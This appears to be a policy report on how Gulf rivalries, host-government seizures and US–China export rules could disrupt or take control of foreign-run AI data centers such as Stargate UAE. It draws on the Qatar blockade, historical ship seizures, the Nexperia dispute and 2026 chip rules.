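In a quarrel between Gulf monarchies, each government would normally keep control of its own territory, unlike in Sudan, where two armies fought over a single network inside one country. A hostile neighbor therefore could not easily seize an AI campus, but it could still close borders, block payments or cut off supplies. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt used measures like these against Qatar from June 2017 to January 2021, though the UAE kept buying Qatari gas throughout.

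### What the blockade cut

Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar on June 5, 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism and of being too friendly with Iran. Qatar denied supporting terrorism. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, and all four countries closed their airspace to Qatar Airways. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain gave Qatari citizens 14 days to leave, so a Qatari engineer working in Abu Dhabi would have had to go even if he had a valid contract.

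In one of the first moves against Qatar, the Saudi central bank issued an order advising against trading with Qatari banks in Qatari riyals, according to Mondaq's *The Reality Of UAE-Saudi Tensions*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE then ended all trade with Qatar.

The shipping rules were less consistent. On June 7, Abu Dhabi's petroleum ports authority lifted its restrictions on international tankers sailing to or from Qatar, then reimposed them that night, according to Gulf Times' *UAE needs Qatar's natural gas to keep Dubai's lights on*. By mid-June the UAE had eased its ban at Fujairah, where many Qatari vessels stop. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the feared blockade of gas shipping was in fact a "sporadic boycott."

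Legal remedies took years. Qatar complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, in October 2017. The blockading states argued that the agency had no right to hear the case, and the International Court of Justice did not reject their appeals until July 2020, according to *GCC Crisis*, a timeline by Qatar's Government Communications Office. The blockade ended less than six months later, when Gulf leaders signed an agreement at AlUla in Saudi Arabia.

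### Why the gas kept flowing

The Dolphin pipeline carries Qatari gas 364 km under the sea to Abu Dhabi, and some of the gas goes on to Oman. In 2017, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owned 51% of the company that ran the pipeline. Occidental, an American company, and Total, a French one, owned the rest.

Qatar supplied the UAE with 1.8 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day through the Dolphin pipeline throughout the blockade, although either government could have stopped the flow. This met about a fifth of the UAE's gas demand, according to an analyst quoted by S&P Global's Carpenter and Saadi (2021). A day after the blockade began, officials in both countries said that Qatar had no plan to shut the pipeline (Reuters' *Qatar has no plan to shut Dolphin gas pipeline to UAE* (2017)).

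The UAE had an obvious reason to leave the pipeline alone. Imported gas generated about half its electricity at the time, according to Gulf Times, and the alternative, liquefied gas, was more expensive.

Qatar kept supplying gas to the UAE even though it was the one under blockade. Saad al-Kaabi, the head of the state-owned company Qatar Petroleum, said that the blockade counted as force majeure, an event outside a company's control that excuses it from a contract. Qatar could therefore have closed the pipeline, but al-Kaabi called the Emiratis "brothers" and said it had decided not to cut the gas "now" (Natural Gas World's *Qatar to Keep Supplying Gas to UAE*), which left open the possibility of cutting it later.

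Qatar also had commercial reasons to keep the gas flowing. It was the world's largest exporter of liquefied gas, and its customers in Asia and Europe would have worried about their own contracts if it had cut off a buyer over a political dispute. A shutdown would also have hurt Oman, which had not joined the blockade. When the pipeline failed for several days in April 2019, Qatar even sent the UAE extra liquefied gas, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Qatar ships LNG to UAE after Dolphin pipeline outage* (2019).

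### The electricity grid and the internet

The six Gulf monarchies share an electricity grid run from Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Qatar's link crosses Saudi territory (Sputnik Arabic, *من الكويت إلى عُمان بطول 1400 كيلومتر*, 2026), so Saudi Arabia could have cut it. In March 2019, Jamal Al Khalaf, the head of a Qatari power company, said the link "has not been disconnected" (Dizon, *Qatar ready to export electricity to GCC countries*, 2019). He called the blockade unjust in the same interview, so he had little reason to make the Saudis look better.

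Qatar probably stayed connected to the Gulf grid because disconnecting it would have achieved little. Qatar could generate 11,300 MW and needed at most 8,500 MW, while its link to the grid carried only about 750 MW. The Gulf states mostly used the grid in emergencies and returned the electricity in kind, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar has 750MW connected to the GCC grid system*, so there was hardly any trade to stop. Disconnecting Qatar would mainly have reduced the other states' own backup supply.

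Saudi Arabia and the UAE blocked Al Jazeera's website and other Qatari news sites in May 2017, after hackers used Qatar's state news agency to publish false remarks attributed to the emir. The block limited what people in those two countries could read, but Qatar stayed online throughout the blockade. That doesn't prove that its direct links with its neighbors kept working, because internet traffic can take another route.

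### The Saudi–UAE dispute

Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened together in Yemen's civil war in 2015 but came to support different groups. In December 2025, UAE-backed southern separatists advanced close to the Saudi border. Saudi Arabia condemned the UAE's role and bombed a UAE-linked weapons shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla. The UAE then announced that it had withdrawn all its forces from Yemen, according to The Straits Times' *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026).

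The quarrel extended beyond Yemen. *Saudi Arabia’s dispute with the UAE exposes a deeper regional power struggle* (Al Lawati, 2026) reported that Saudi officials also feared the effects of Emirati policy in Sudan, across the Red Sea from the kingdom. Saudi Arabia supports Sudan's army, while the UAE denies widespread accusations that it has armed the RSF.

In January 2026 Saudi state television accused the UAE of "investing in chaos," and the Saudi analyst Soliman Al-Okaily raised the possibility of "painful economic" measures (Kurdistan24's *Saudi-UAE Media War Exposes Deepening Gulf Rift After Yemen Clashes*). The UAE mostly declined to respond.

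It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia ever took such measures. In July, Emirati executives reported that payments from Saudi Arabia had been stalling or bouncing back since May, and trucks were waiting up to several days to enter the kingdom. Saudi Arabia announced no change of policy, and Mondaq's account gives no official explanation. The timing is suggestive, because on May 1 the UAE had left OPEC, the oil exporters' group that Saudi Arabia leads in practice. The head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company said the exit was "not aimed at anyone" (Geo News' *New UAE oil pipeline bypassing Hormuz 50% complete ahead of 2027 start* (2026)). But the war was disrupting trade across the region and could explain at least some of the delays.

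Relations have since improved. On July 21 the officials responsible for the media in each country posted similar messages of friendship at exactly the same time, according to *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity* (Azhari, 2026). On September 29 Sheikh Mansour, the UAE vice president and a brother of the president, met the Saudi crown prince in the kingdom, the first visit there by a senior Emirati official since the rift. By October the UAE was publicly supporting Saudi Arabia against Houthi attacks, though its leaders still stressed their "strategic independence" (MEED, *Abu Dhabi mends fences with Riyadh*, 2026).

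### Iran as a common enemy

This reconciliation supports the view that a shared fear of Iran keeps the Gulf monarchies together. They have also helped one another during the war. Members of the shared grid with spare electricity supplied those that the fighting had hit hardest, according to MEES. Qatar, which its neighbors had tried to isolate a few years earlier, now chairs the grid authority. About a third of Qatar's liquefied gas exports in September went to Kuwait (Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026)).

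The blockade is evidence against this view. Disagreement about how to treat Iran was one of its causes, and according to Carpenter and Saadi, the blockade then pushed Qatar closer to Iran. The present war has not stopped every quarrel either. The UAE left OPEC two months after the war began, and the payment problems started soon afterward. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *US-Israeli attacks on Iran and global energy impacts* took the exit from OPEC as a sign of weak coordination among the Gulf states. The UAE has also turned to Israel for help with air defense, while Saudi Arabia has turned to Pakistan.

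Conflict with Iran seems to limit how far the two governments will take a quarrel, but it doesn't remove the reasons for it. According to Mondaq's analysis, a repeat of the 2017 blockade is unlikely, partly because neither country can risk scaring off foreign businesses during the war, though the two may compete more openly once relations with Iran settle down. If so, a blockade could become more likely just as the threat of missile attack falls.

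### How a quarrel could reach a campus in Abu Dhabi

Gas is the UAE's most important import from a neighbor. The country normally imports about 1.7 billion cubic feet a day through the Dolphin pipeline from Qatar, according to *How UAE's Adnoc is building a gas strategy* (Mills, 2026). The 1 GW gas plant planned for data centers at Al Dhafra would need roughly 160 million cubic feet a day at full load, assuming it turned half the fuel's energy into electricity. That is less than a tenth of the Dolphin supply, so the UAE could probably fuel this one plant even if Qatar closed the pipeline.

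The whole country would still be short of gas, and officials would have to decide who went without electricity. An AI cluster would be an obvious candidate because it uses a lot of power and can pause some of its work, while homes in the Gulf need air conditioning and many desalination plants need gas or electricity. The war has reduced the margin for such a loss. In March an attack shut the Shah gas field, which supplies at least 500 million cubic feet a day, about three times what the Al Dhafra plant would use (Reuters' *Energy Flow Stressed with Fujairah Port, Shah Gas Field Attacks* (2026)).

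Qatar has even less reason to close the pipeline now than it had in 2017, because the pipeline is one of the few ways to export gas while the Strait of Hormuz is blocked. The contract expires in 2032, and Mills reports that the UAE aims to produce all the gas it needs by 2030. If the UAE misses that target, Qatar could press for better terms, but the UAE would have years of warning.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable gas supply to withhold, but it could cut the UAE off from the grid's other members to the north. The UAE would then lose a useful backup, a connection it is enlarging from 2.4 to 3.5 GW. Even the enlarged connection could not fully power the Abu Dhabi campus at its planned 5 GW.

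Saudi Arabia could also disrupt data traffic by refusing new overland fiber lines or delaying repairs to existing ones. These lines cross the kingdom and bypass the threatened cables in the Red Sea. Training a model on one campus would be less affected, because it needs little outside traffic once the data has arrived, than a service that answers customers' questions and needs a constant connection. The UAE also has cables on its eastern coast, outside the Strait of Hormuz, so Saudi Arabia alone could make the UAE's connections slower and less reliable but probably couldn't cut it off.

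Saudi Arabia could more simply ban its banks and government agencies from using data centers in the UAE, perhaps by tightening its existing rules on sensitive data. The ban would most affect data centers built for customers in the region. Stargate UAE would be less exposed, because its capacity is for American companies that can sell it in many other countries.

Saudi Arabia already presses foreign companies to move their regional offices there. In 2021 it announced that from 2024 its government would stop giving contracts to companies with regional headquarters elsewhere, a rule widely understood as a challenge to Dubai. According to Mondaq's analysis, a worse rift could force multinationals to choose between Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Exxon and Total avoided such a choice during the blockade of Qatar and worked on both sides. Mills told Carpenter and Saadi that there was "always an understanding"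 that big oil companies operate in opposing countries. An AI company could likewise satisfy both governments by opening an office in each country, but not if one government demanded that it withdraw from a data center in the other country.

Saudi Arabia might do more damage by lobbying Washington. In January it reportedly asked the Trump administration to sanction the UAE for supporting the RSF, but the administration refused. Depending on whom they covered, the sanctions could have stopped new chips from reaching Abu Dhabi more effectively than any border closure in the Gulf.

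Gulf states could reduce their dependence on any one site by backing up each other's data. Yasir Atalan, of the research center CSIS, told EnterpriseAM that the region would need to treat its AI investments as a shared project, though each state is now building its own. Sharing would help protect data against missile strikes, but if the UAE kept its only backup in Saudi Arabia, it could lose access to that backup in the next quarrel between the two countries.

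### When disruption could become a change of control

All these measures could make a campus slower, costlier or temporarily useless without removing its operator. Dolphin is good evidence that an operator can stay in place even during a bitter quarrel. The company processes its gas at a plant in Ras Laffan, on Qatar's coast, and is mostly owned by Abu Dhabi, one of the governments that blockaded Qatar. Qatar nevertheless appears to have left the company in charge of the plant throughout the three and a half years of the blockade. But Qatar wanted to keep selling the gas, and a seizure would also have harmed Occidental and Total.

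A long shortage is the most likely way for disruption to lead to a change of control. The operators would lose some computing time if the UAE reduced the campus's power for an afternoon, but if the cuts lasted for months, the government might start choosing which customers got electricity and so decide what ran, as it might in a war. The operators could make this less likely by agreeing in advance how much power the government could cut and by keeping the right to choose which work to pause.

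A quarrel could also bring in troops. Kuwait's emir, who mediated in the blockade, said in September 2017 that military action had been averted. Turkey had sent soldiers to support Qatar, which also hosted the largest American air base in the region. Saudi troops would have an easier route into Abu Dhabi than Iranian troops, because Saudi Arabia shares a long land border with the emirate. But American forces are based in Abu Dhabi too, and the analysts Al Lawati consulted did not expect the Saudi–UAE rift to become a direct conflict.

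Supporting a rival prince would take fewer resources than invading. In August 2017 King Salman received Sheikh Abdullah bin Ali, from a branch of Qatar's ruling family that had lost power in 1972, and Saudi media promoted him as an alternative to the emir. The effort failed because he had no following in Qatar that could remove the emir. The emir's own father had taken power in 1995 and survived a foreign-backed plot. A neighbor would have a better chance in Abu Dhabi if the ruling family were already divided over the succession and one of the claimants had men at the gate of the data center campus.

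## When a host takes foreign-owned technology: Ottoman battleships 1914, Norwegian ships 1917, Nexperia 2025

A host government can take control of foreign-owned technology without a coup, an invasion or a dispute with a neighbor. Three governments have done so when they were not at war with the owner's country. In 1914 Britain took two battleships that its shipyards were building for the Ottoman Empire. In 1917 the United States took ships under construction for Norwegian owners. In 2025 the Dutch government gave itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker.

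A government may take an asset to use it or to keep it from a rival. An operator needs to know which motive it faces, because a government that wants to use an AI cluster has to keep it running, while one that only wants to deny it to a rival can leave it switched off.

### Britain takes two Ottoman battleships

In July 1914 British yards were finishing two battleships for the Ottomans, the Reşadiye and the Sultan Osman. The Sultan Osman had more heavy guns than any earlier battleship and was due for completion in August, according to the history blog Roads to the Great War (2025). *The Impact of the Confiscation of the Turkish Dreadnoughts* recounts that on July 27 the admiral in charge of Britain's advisory mission to the Ottoman navy ordered part of the fleet to sea to escort the new ships home.

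Four days later Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, had British sailors board the Reşadiye. Britain took the Sultan Osman on August 3, the day before it went to war with Germany. The historian Conlin (2021) writes in *'Our Dear Reşadiye'* that Churchill consulted few people. He wanted to stop Ottoman sailors from boarding the ship and raising their flag, which would have made a seizure harder to defend diplomatically. More than 500 Ottoman officials and sailors were waiting at the shipyards, according to History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye*.

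Britain had a weak legal case for the seizure. The government seems to have relied on the national emergency, but Britain was still at peace and had no statute that clearly allowed it to take a friendly country's warships. The Foreign Office then asked the Ottomans to transfer the contract and offered to repay what they had paid the builder, which would have turned the seizure into a purchase. Some historians call the seizure flagrantly illegal, but Conlin leaves the question open.

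In April 1914 the Ottoman navy minister demanded stronger assurances that Britain could not seize the additional warships he was ordering. Britain guaranteed those ships only in late October, about a week before the two countries went to war.

### The payment and the Ottoman alliance with Germany

Conlin used bank and company records to show that loans paid for the battleships. Many Ottomans believed that public donations had paid for them, and History Ireland repeats the claim. When Britain seized the Reşadiye, the Ottomans had paid about £1.06 million, 59% of the ship's price or 36% of its total cost including interest.

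The belief that donations had paid for the ships made the dispute harder to settle. In August, Britain offered compensation and a guarantee against Greek aggression. Mallet (1914), the British ambassador, reported that the Ottoman war minister had reacted favorably to a message from Churchill about compensation. But the head of the Ottoman government replied that no cabinet could sell ships that the nation had paid for by subscription.

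He changed his mind on September 9, but by then the Ottomans had let two German warships through the Dardanelles and failed to intern their crews, as a neutral country should have. The Royal Navy's administrators therefore refused to pay a lump sum during the war. The Ottomans in turn failed to pay £113,780 due that month on the Reşadiye's loans. After the war, the builder, the bank and diplomats spent more than a decade working out who owed what.

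Historians disagree about how much the seizure pushed the Ottomans into the war on Germany's side. History Ireland describes it as probably the event that did most to poison relations with Britain, and British consuls reported that it was turning public opinion toward Germany. But the Ottoman government signed its secret alliance with Germany on August 2, only two days after the first seizure, and the talks had started before Churchill acted. The government then stayed out of the fighting for almost three months.

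Conlin concludes that the seizure was only a contributing factor. Britain also requisitioned warships that its yards were building for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Greece, and none of those countries joined Germany. This supports Conlin's view, though few of those countries attached as much national pride to the ships as the Ottomans did.

### The United States takes Norwegian ships

Norway stayed neutral in the First World War, but its shipowners lost many vessels, and from July 1915 they ordered replacements from American yards. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, it needed ships to carry troops and supplies. In June, Congress let the president take ships, shipyards and shipbuilding contracts in return for "just compensation." An owner who thought the president's figure was too low would receive 75% of it and could sue for the rest.

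On August 3, 1917, the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a company owned by the US government, requisitioned 437 steel vessels, almost every large merchant ship under construction in the United States. European buyers had ordered more than half the tonnage.

The Norwegians had some warning. Their envoy in Washington had protested against the planned law in February. In July the State Department agreed not to take the Norwegian ships, or at least the completed ones, until a mission led by the explorer Fridtjof Nansen had arrived. On October 6 the head of the US Shipping Board told Nansen that the United States would keep the ships. Norway could not easily retaliate, because Nansen had also come to ask for American food.

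### What counted as a taking

The two governments could not agree on compensation, so in 1921 they sent 15 claims to arbitration. According to the award, published as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norway v. United States of America (Norwegian Shipowner's Claims)* (1922), Norway claimed $13.2 million, or more than $18 million with interest, and the United States offered about $2.7 million. The United States argued that it had taken only the unfinished ships and the materials for them, not the contracts under which the yards were building them.

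The tribunal ruled that the contracts were property and that the United States had taken them. The Fleet Corporation had told the yards to refuse further payments from the Norwegians, finish the ships to the same plans and transfer ownership to the government, in effect putting itself in the buyers' place. It kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the buyers had already paid. Three of the claims succeeded even though the yard never started the ships, because the buyers had lost their right to have them built.

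The United States also argued that it owed nothing for contracts that a government order had made impossible to carry out. The tribunal thought that a shipyard might use that defense against a customer, but that a government could not use its own order as a defense against another government.

The tribunal thought the August order left open whether the United States wanted the ships for good or only for the war. It therefore dated the full taking from October 6, when the United States told Norway that it was keeping title. The tribunal accepted that the government had acted in good faith to meet a wartime need. But it found no good reason to keep the ships after June 1919, when the emergency was over and other owners had already got some of their ships back.

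A legal digest entry, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norway and United States (Requisition of Shipbuilding Contracts Case)* (1922), lists the case under "angary," a warring state's right to take neutral property within its reach if it pays the owner. Payment may have to be delayed on a battlefield, but the tribunal saw no excuse for delay at shipyards in America, where officials had plenty of time to value what they were taking.

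The tribunal awarded Norway $11,995,000, including five years' interest, about four and a half times the American offer. The American arbitrator refused to attend the announcement. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes called the award "confused, poorly reasoned" but advised President Harding to pay it, in a letter the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to President Harding*.

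Hughes thought that refusing to pay would damage America's standing when it wanted other countries to respect arbitration. Another reason to pay was a treaty, first signed with Sweden in 1783, that barred each country from seizing the other's ships and goods for any public purpose. The treaty had not prevented the taking, and Norway had agreed to leave it out of the case, but Hughes worried that Norway could raise it in a new one if the United States got the award thrown out.

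The United States paid about $12.2 million in February 1923, five and a half years after the requisition order. It refused to accept the ruling as a precedent, according to Press Association's *Commandeered Ships*.

The tribunal's reasoning would help a company such as OpenAI, which may own neither the buildings nor the chips at Stargate UAE. If the Emirati government ordered G42 to give OpenAI's computing time to someone else, OpenAI could argue that the government had taken its contract, even if officials had not seized any equipment. But it would need a tribunal with the power to hear the case. The United States and the UAE do not appear to have an investment treaty that would let the company bring a claim itself, so it would depend on the arbitration clauses in its contracts or on help from the US government.

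### The Netherlands intervenes at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. Factories in Europe made the wafers, the thin silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, and plants in China packaged the chips. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

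Dutch officials feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production to China. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure supplies in an emergency. For a year he could block or reverse major decisions, such as moving equipment abroad or dismissing managers. Wingtech still owned Nexperia, and the factories kept working.

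A day later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng at the request of other Nexperia executives. The court soon put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator, so Wingtech still owned those shares but could no longer vote them.

China retaliated on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. Later that month the Dutch headquarters, citing payment disputes, stopped sending wafers to Dongguan (Jacobs, *Nexperia China begins making its own chips after split with Dutch parent*), which left each side with half of a production line.

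China began exempting chips for civilian use in November, after talks with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, but he could no longer end the dispute himself. The court's measures were still in force a year later, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

### The Chinese operations break away

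Nexperia China began looking for other wafers in late 2025. By August 2026, less than 11 months after the cutoff, it claimed to be in mass production, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. In November its chief executive, John Chang, said it had a supply chain inside China from design to packaging and had cut delivery times for some parts from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. It was still moving its existing products to the new system. No outsider seems to have checked these claims.

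Meanwhile, the Dutch headquarters could no longer tell what its subsidiaries were doing. In October 2026 it complained that it had received no substantive response to its requests for their financial data (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). It then sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

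Wingtech has rejected a proposal to divide Nexperia's operations. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Reuniting them would be harder now than a year ago because the Chinese half depends less on European wafers.

Control of Nexperia's operations depended on where they were. The Dutch government and court could enforce their decisions at the headquarters and the European factories, but they could not make managers in Dongguan obey. China could stop trucks from leaving Dongguan but had no power over a factory in Germany.

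### The three cases compared

| | Ottoman battleships | Norwegian ships | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Use in the Royal Navy, and denial to a possible enemy | Use in the American war effort | Mainly denial of technology and production to China |
| Public warning | Almost none | About six months from Norway's protest to the requisition order | Almost none |
| Compensation | Britain offered it, then refused a lump sum during the war | About $12.2 million, after five and a half years | Apparently none, since Wingtech kept ownership |
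| Retaliation | Unpaid debts and greater hostility to Britain | None of importance | Export ban within four days |

Retaliation depended mostly on what the owner's country could withhold. Norway needed American food more than the United States needed anything from Norway. China controlled the plant that packaged most of Nexperia's chips, so it could hurt European carmakers within weeks.

The American case gave the longest warning because the government first asked Congress for new powers. The Dutch minister already had a suitable law, and Churchill acted without one. An operator can follow a bill through a legislature, but might get no public warning if the government already has the powers it needs. In Abu Dhabi, the ruler can issue a decree, so a long public debate is unlikely.

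### Taking for use and taking to deny

The United States kept the Norwegian ships' builders at work because it wanted finished ships. A Gulf government that claimed computing capacity during a war would likewise want the operator's engineers to stay. The operator could then bargain over payment, what the government could run on the machines and when it would return them. The Norwegian case shows the risk of a late return, since the United States kept the ships after it no longer needed them.

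The Dutch minister wanted to stop Nexperia's owner from moving the company's assets, and a veto was enough for that. He was also partly trying to secure the use of the chips, because he wanted Europe to have them in a future emergency. A Gulf government might also act to deny the operator the use of a data center, perhaps because Washington or Beijing had pressed it to choose a side. It could close the site and leave the chips idle. The operator would gain little by threatening to withdraw its engineers, because the government would want the cluster idle anyway.

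An attempt to remove an asset can also prompt the host to seize it. Churchill acted before the Ottoman crew could take possession of the Reşadiye, and the Dutch minister acted because he believed production was leaving Europe. If OpenAI and Oracle started loading chips onto trucks during a crisis, Emirati officials might close the site that day. It would make sense for the companies to delete their models first, since that would attract much less attention.

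### What an AI campus shares with these assets

Like merchant ships in 1917, advanced AI chips are valuable to many users and hard to replace quickly. Stargate UAE is still under construction, as the ships were. A host could take over an unfinished campus before the operators installed anything they could lock, but it would then have to obtain the missing chips itself.

The United States could retaliate by stopping chip exports, much as Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers. Nexperia China claims it replaced those wafers in under a year, but Jacobs describes Nexperia's products as relatively simple. The UAE would find it much harder to replace Nvidia's most advanced systems, although it could keep using those already installed.

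The Royal Navy had trained crews who could sail the seized battleships, and the Reşadiye fought at Jutland in 1916 as HMS Erin. A host without the operators' passwords would find an AI cluster harder to take over.

The Dutch could suspend Nexperia's chief executive because its headquarters was in the Netherlands. The UAE has no such power over OpenAI or Oracle, whose headquarters are in the United States. But it could veto decisions at G42, an Emirati company, without changing the Americans' contracts.

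Friendly relations and strong legal institutions did not prevent any of these takings. Britain was helping to run the Ottoman navy, the United States had a treaty with Norway that seemed to forbid the seizure, and the Netherlands had let Wingtech own Nexperia for six years. We know about these cases because a government intervened, and much foreign-owned technology is never taken, so they can't show how often hosts do this.

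The law mattered more afterward. Norway eventually got its money, and Wingtech can fight the Dutch measures in court. An American company might be less likely to win in Abu Dhabi, where the ruling family has far more influence over the courts. Its best protection would probably be an agreement, made before any emergency, that names an outside tribunal, sets a method for valuing the equipment and the lost computing time, and requires the government to return the site by a fixed date.

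## How a US–China crisis could force the Gulf hosts to choose

A host government might also act against an operator under pressure from another great power. The Gulf monarchies rely on the United States for military protection and AI chips, but China is the largest trading partner of both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with roughly $100 billion a year in trade with each before the war. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might demand that the Gulf states take its side, including over who may use their data centers. The American operators in Abu Dhabi could then lose their campus because the host took it or because Washington ordered them to leave.

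### What the UAE gave up and what it kept

In November 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American intelligence agencies suspected China of secretly building a military facility at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi, where a Chinese state company ran a container terminal. Emirati officials denied that the site was military but stopped the work after the Americans objected. Leaked American documents later suggested that construction had resumed.

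The UAE refused a larger request at about the same time. Washington wanted it to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G phone network before buying F-35 fighter jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the purchase and kept the equipment. Two months later it announced plans to buy Chinese training jets.

To get AI chips, the Emirati company G42 held secret talks with the US Commerce Department and agreed to sell its holdings in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei chips from its data centers, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a seat on its board. Washington already has some say over who enters an Emirati data center. When it approved chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, it required limits on entry by people from countries under American embargo, according to War on the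 Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025).

The break with China was incomplete. G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went to Lunate, another investment firm that Phenomenal World links to Sheikh Tahnoon. The UAE still works with China on 5G, drones and military technology, and two of Abu Dhabi's largest state funds still invest in China. Tahnoon seems to have cut Chinese ties mainly at G42, which needed American chips.

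### The chip rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies. No Arab country had received that status before, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). BIS also took the UAE off two lists of countries that face tighter controls, one for missile concerns and the other for chemical and biological weapons concerns.

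BIS kept its license requirement for exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE and exempted only listed recipients (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | None stated |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed | April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
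| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | None stated |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define a US company. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, said they might qualify by moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent company, or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. If G42 came under an American parent, OpenAI and Oracle would have an American-owned landlord, but Abu Dhabi would still control the police and the power supply.

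The deadline could also affect chips for Stargate UAE. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 is either one, new shipments could need a license after April 6, even though OpenAI and Oracle remain approved. G42's exact role in those shipments does not appear to be public.

The rule also covers transfers inside the UAE. Oracle could not legally hand its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a license. But the armed forces are on the list, so the rule apparently would not stop Oracle from handing them the chips under an Emirati requisition order. BIS could still use its separate controls on how recipients use the chips, or take the armed forces off the list.

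### New limits on Chinese customers

Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them by renting computing time in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 restricted this, with the stated aim of stopping companies from getting around the export controls (BIS 2026).

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip power. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would reach it, a tiny fraction of a 200 MW cluster.

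The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data center starts selling that much computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The UAE's approved recipients keep their exemption from the ordinary license requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but American-run data centers have no exemption from the limits on Chinese customers.

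A court might not uphold all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and supported a bill to give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the power it now claims, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Saudi Arabia's narrower license

Washington can revoke Humain's chip license for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that this access "may be ephemeral." But if Washington revoked the license, it might lose influence over how Humain used the chips it already had. The UAE's status is part of a published regulation, so withdrawing it would take a more public decision.

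Huawei has run a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since 2023. The state oil company, Aramco, has installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in its data centers in Dammam, and a state-owned manufacturer has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. But Park doubts that Chinese ties explain the difference in access, since the UAE has them too. She points to the UAE's closer defense relationship with the United States and to the American export-control officer stationed in the UAE.

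If the UAE broke with Washington, it would lose more than AI chips. The July rule also made it easier for approved Emirati buyers to get military equipment, satellites and technology for desalination, oil and nuclear power. If Washington withdrew their approved status, it would hurt American companies and could discourage Emirati investment in the United States, which the Commerce Department values at over $1 trillion. China would risk losing access to Gulf oil and to Dubai, a trading hub for many Chinese companies.

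### The United States and China in late 2026

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met on November 19 in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. According to Beijing, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and Trump said that Washington did not support Taiwanese independence. That is the usual American wording. The White House had not issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared.

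The two countries still have a trade truce, but China's exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need, remain far below their earlier level (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). The restrictions on Chinese customers took effect on the day of the meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has not yet approved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. Fakti.bg's *Expert* reports that Zack Cooper, of the American Enterprise Institute, called that decision probably the most important one to watch and expected tensions to rise over the next few months.

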